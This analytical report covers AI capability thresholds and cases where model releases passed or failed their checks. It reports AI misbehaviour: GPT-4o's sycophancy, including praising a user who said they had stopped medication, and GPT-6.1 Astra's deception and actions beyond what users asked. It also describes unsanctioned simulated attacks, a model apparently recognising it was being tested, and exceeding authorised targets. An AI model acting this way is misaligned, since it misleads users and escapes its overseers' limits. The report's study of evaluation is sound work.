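| Second long task | 0.87 | 0.80 | Above |
| Questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the expert average | Above |
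| Design test | 1 of 10 targets | 10 of 10 | Below |
| Simulated influence campaigns | 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 | A range associated with the upper threshold | Within the range, but inconclusive |

In the first four rows, the line marks what Anthropic calls notable capability, which differs from the threshold in its policy. A model crosses the policy threshold if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training who wants to make and use such a weapon. The scores alone show that Mythos 5.1 has notable capability on three of the four tests, but deciding whether it has crossed the policy threshold requires judgement. Anthropic judges that it has, while adding that full confidence is difficult and that the test results show only that it may have.

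The precise scores made little difference to that judgement, because Anthropic already treated weaker models as having this ability, as a precaution. A score of 0.79 on the first task would probably have changed nothing. A decision that depended on a margin of 0.01 would be hard to defend. When Anthropic updated the software for the image questions, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers differences of that size meaningless.

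The result of 1 in 10 offers limited reassurance. To reach even the "low concern" line, a model must meet five criteria for all ten targets, so one that succeeded on nine would still fall below it. Requiring success every time makes sense when customers depend on a chatbot, but someone trying to cause harm may need only one success. Anthropic doesn't rely on this result. It warns that the automatic grader may reject some workable answers and accept some that would fail in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test.

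A second policy threshold concerns *new* weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Mythos 5.1's average score on a related design task was above the 75th percentile of the 57 human specialists who had taken it, which was the first of two cut-offs for notable capability. The model also beat a specialised biological model on a prediction task. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold.

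That conclusion rests on expert judgement. In trials with specialists, Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged them, and made mistakes that took expertise to notice. The biologists' median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a zero. No one gave it the top rating, which meant its help was comparable to a world-leading expert's.

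These are better reasons than a test score, because they bear directly on whether the model could replace a specialist. But most of the specialists used the earlier snapshot, which had no safety training. Anthropic suspects that this made the weaknesses somewhat worse, and says it modestly reduces its confidence. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 broader biological safeguards than weaker models have, without declaring that it had crossed the threshold. A developer that adds safeguards in this way faces less serious consequences if its judgement is wrong.

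Anthropic let its own judgement override the test scores for influence campaigns. To reach the upper threshold, a model must run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and win people's trust and change their beliefs over time. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 in two scenarios, while no earlier Claude model in the comparison had scored above 26. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and because Claude models, not people, played the targets.

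Both reasons are fair, but the second was true before anyone ran the test. If success against simulated people can't show that a model has crossed the threshold, the only possible results were "below the threshold" and "inconclusive". Anthropic is developing a replacement test.

For automated AI research, Anthropic has stopped running its older automated tests, because recent models beat the best human results on many of them. It relies mainly on its staff's experience with Mythos 5.1, which it says is not close to replacing its researchers. It also measures the pace of its own progress, but many of those measurements are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't check them.

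### The "zone of ambiguity"

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold it had set for automated AI research. In the same announcement, it said that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone.

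Two weeks later, in a post introducing version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its main example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

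Once harmless models also begin to exceed the threshold, a high score may be only weak evidence that a model has the dangerous ability, even though the test no longer rules it out. If 80% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones would score above the threshold, a high score multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy kept capability thresholds but changed what follows from them. Anthropic had described the earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe what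 the models can do, how they could cause harm and how well the safeguards work, then assess the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic had already replaced the policy's predetermined tests in October 2024 with a requirement to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

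### Fixed thresholds or risk reports

A fixed threshold commits the developer before it knows the result, which makes it harder to change the threshold quietly just before a launch. Outsiders can also check whether the developer kept its commitment by comparing the test result with the threshold. Anthropic's promise to pause added to the pressure to comply. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged the company's reputation, while an actual pause would have been a credible sign that it considered the danger serious. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

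However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. A footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Fixed thresholds also give a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed one, if doing so would lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic gave this incentive as a reason for changing the policy.

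Even a precise definition can need interpretation. Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated AI research in February 2026, clarified the new one in April and revised it in July. One way to meet the July version is for AI progress to double its earlier rate. If models normally improve ninefold a year in effective compute, doubling the rate means improving 81-fold in a year, or two years' progress in one. But it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, which can't be settled by measurement.

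In a Risk Report, a company can weigh evidence that no single test captures, and can admit that a risk is high without triggering a pause. The report can also cover models that only the company's own staff use. The main objection is that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Williams and Freund describe this as Anthropic "grading its own homework", though on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that the company wouldn't keep. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's latest update, similarly criticises Google DeepMind's reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

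The two approaches can work together. Readers can question Anthropic's verdict on influence campaigns because the company published the score and said it fell in the threshold range. If the company had published only its conclusion that the risk was acceptable, they wouldn't have known there was anything to question. A developer could set its tests and thresholds in advance, apply the stronger safeguards whenever a model crosses a threshold, and allow an exception only after an outside reviewer has examined the reasons. When a wrong pass could be catastrophic, it is better to set thresholds low and accept frequent false alarms, so the developer would need this procedure often.

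### Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test such a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, and must do so before putting it on the market or into service.

A metric is what the test measures, such as the share of qualified applicants that a hiring tool wrongly rejects. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often something may happen. For example, the provider might require that share to be below 5%, with enough test cases to be 95% confident that it is. The article gives no figures. It stops a provider from choosing the threshold after seeing the results, but it doesn't by itself stop the provider from choosing a lenient threshold.

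Setting a pass-fail threshold is easier for a hiring tool than for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose. The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so Article 9(8) doesn't require Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI to set thresholds for the dangerous abilities in their frameworks.

The requirement was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

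## Faulty releases that passed their checks

Between May 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI published one detailed account of a faulty release that had passed its checks, and Anthropic published two. The three accounts describe seven separate faults, which got past the checks for different reasons.

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking out.

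According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the other reward signals OpenAI uses in reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

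OpenAI ran four kinds of checks. Offline tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and bad answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts also talked to the model in what staff called "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old version.

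The update generally did well in offline tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models include "don't be sycophantic". Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between acting on their concerns and relying on the favourable test results, and it released the update.

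The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for users. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or the scores it requires for a release, so outsiders couldn't verify the improvements.

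This false pass resulted from a missing test and a decision to override a warning. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new training had just begun to use as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. A simple metamorphic test might have done better. For example, testers could have shown the model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and required similar assessments.

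### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that run its models, not in the models themselves. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

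On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies or obvious errors into code. At about the same time, it rewrote the code that chooses each next word. Engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could change whether the bug appeared.

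Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. The evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a faulty line of code may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test.

The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose a model normally passes 90% of a test's questions, and every misrouted request fails. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the score by only 0.7 points. To detect that drop four times out of five, a team would need to run about 28,000 questions before the fault and as many after it.

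Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company opened an investigation in late August and deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It reversed the faulty server setting after eight days.

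The word-choice bug lasted about nine days on Claude Haiku 3.5. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a notice in which Anthropic described two incidents as resolved. Three days later, after complaints about Claude Opus 3, Anthropic reversed the word-choice change on that model too.

Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

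A program that counts short requests arriving at the long-text servers may be a better remedy for the misrouting than an improved quality test. It could have raised an alarm at the first misrouted request.

The fault also affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than average.

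### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic made three overlapping changes to Claude Code. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses for reasoning could make the program look frozen. On 26 March, it began deleting the model's older reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added the length limit that made the agent worse at programming.

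In tests, the lower default gave slightly less intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The deletion change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The length limit also passed its internal tests.

Users still noticed the problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted towards editing straight away instead of researching first. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reversed the lower default after 34 days, fixed the deletion bug after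 15 and withdrew the length limit after four.

The deletion bug was hard to find because the staff's version of Claude Code differed from the public one. An internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A test can simulate the wait by moving a clock forward, but its author has to think to test idle sessions.

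InfoQ attributes all three misses to different internal versions, the unusual conditions of the deletion bug and an evaluation suite that was too narrow. That explanation doesn't fit the lower default, because the tests had measured a loss of quality. Anthropic considered the loss worth the shorter waits, and users disagreed. More testing of the model would not have shown whether people preferred higher quality or shorter waits.

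The length limit passed its checks because the test suite was too narrow. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the agent's instructions and measured the effects with a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed the 3% drop with the limit in place. One drop among many evaluations could easily be chance, but this one appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely.

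Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also promised waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality, and said more of its staff would use the exact public version. It is giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic tried this on the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. This was a single success on a bug Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic didn't report the number of false alarms.

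### Why each fault got through

| Fault | Time before the fix | Why it passed | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 days | Missing test, overridden warning | One essay, presented as the user's and as a stranger's |
| Misrouted requests | 30 days | Live system differed from the tested one, insensitive test | A count of short requests on long-text servers |
| Stray characters | 8 days | Missing test | A search for unexpected characters |
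| Wrong word choices | 9 days or more, depending on the model | Insensitive test, fault limited to certain live conditions | A comparison with the exact calculation at many batch sizes |
| Lower default reasoning | 34 days | Decision to accept a measured loss | None, but a trial with users might have shown what they preferred |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 days | Missing test, staff version differed from the public one | A simulated idle hour in the public version |
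| Length limit | 4 days | Missing test | The broader suite |

The checks in the last column are easy to suggest now that the faults are known, but before the releases each would have been one of thousands of equally plausible tests. The times also depend on how visible each fault was. Flattery was obvious to millions of people within days, whereas a fault that made occasional replies slightly worse could continue for a month before anyone found the cause.

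### How often this happens

These cases show how false passes arise, but not how often. When a check catches a regression, developers usually repair it and publish nothing. Suppose one company catches 97 of its 100 faulty changes and another catches seven of ten. Both would have three public failures, although the first misses 3% of its faults and the second misses 30%.

Companies also choose which failures to explain. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share so much technical detail but made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems. Faults that users never noticed are missing from the record, so the published cases are probably easier to notice than the typical false pass. The explanations come mainly from the companies responsible, and outsiders can check the symptoms more easily than the causes.

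OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which allows a rough estimate of how often these updates fail. If the sycophantic update was one of the five, and the only faulty one, the failure rate was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 72%. Even that range is unreliable, because people only started counting updates after one had failed.

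### Releases that checks did stop

The clearest example of a stopped release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

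Stopping was costly for OpenAI, which confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson thinks the decision was right but objects that a private company made it alone. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from a fixed threshold and how much from judgement. If it was a false fail, the public may never find out, because nobody outside the company will use the model.

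Outside testers caught a regression in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received early access on 26 October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a set of high-risk requests that earlier pre-release models had always refused, even with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. An early variant of the new model refused only 2.1% of them. SecureBio reported this within four days, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests.

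With the full set of safeguards, every variant had refused all of these requests, so testing only the finished product would have missed the regression. The repaired variant got its perfect score on the same benchmark that exposed the fault, so a new set of requests would better show whether the repair works more widely.

A developer may also pause a model during limited use, even after it has passed its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Existing evaluations missed several kinds of unwanted behaviour that appeared when a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. An employee quoted by thezvi said the pause slowed OpenAI's own work.

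Other delays are harder to classify. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run. It said it needed to run more safety tests, not that the model had failed one, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

None of these is clearly a case where testers' doubts stopped a release that had good scores. Such cases may exist, but companies have little reason to announce them.

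### Whether the remedies fit the causes

The natural remedy for a missing test is to add more tests. The broader suite that Anthropic now runs would probably have caught the length limit, and a sycophancy test should catch another update as flattering as the one in 2025. More tests also take more computing and staff time and produce more false fails.

A test built from an incident may also cover too little beyond that incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based partly on an earlier security incident, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in the live service, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Yet Jackson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.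 The results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different scenarios and Astra often seemed to know that the institute's were simulated. But they show that a model can score perfectly on one test of staying within limits and do worse on another.

Live testing works well when the live system differs from the tested one. Running known questions through the real servers could reveal misrouting that an offline test would miss, though small faults would still take many questions to detect. Developers can also study users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find new kinds of misbehaviour this way. This method intrudes on users' privacy, and some users encounter the fault before anyone can fix it. It is also less suited to detecting sycophancy, because people may respond warmly to a reply that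 harms them.

A slower release limits how many people a fault reaches. OpenAI's update went from its first users to everyone in about a day, and the company took two more days to recognise the problem. Holding the update at 1% of users over that weekend would have spared most people. However, OpenAI had already given the update to a small group in an A/B test without finding the fault. A longer trial would help only if the company also measured something other than approval.

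Waiting also delays useful improvements, and if teams keep making changes at the same pace, more changes will be tried out at once. That could make faults harder to trace, as the overlapping changes to Claude Code did. For open-weight models, a gradual release offers little protection after publication, because the developer can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

Giving human judgement more weight addresses the decision that OpenAI regretted, but it is hard to know how much more to give it. Suppose ten of 100 updates are faulty, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. Blocking every update they object to would stop eight faulty updates and 27 sound ones. That might be worthwhile for a model with hundreds of millions of users, especially if updates that draw objections are tested for a few more days rather than cancelled.

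Nobody has published the real figures. A company could estimate them by having each tester record a verdict before seeing any scores, then checking months later which objections were justified. The testers would need to use the same version as the public, since Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day and still missed the deletion bug.
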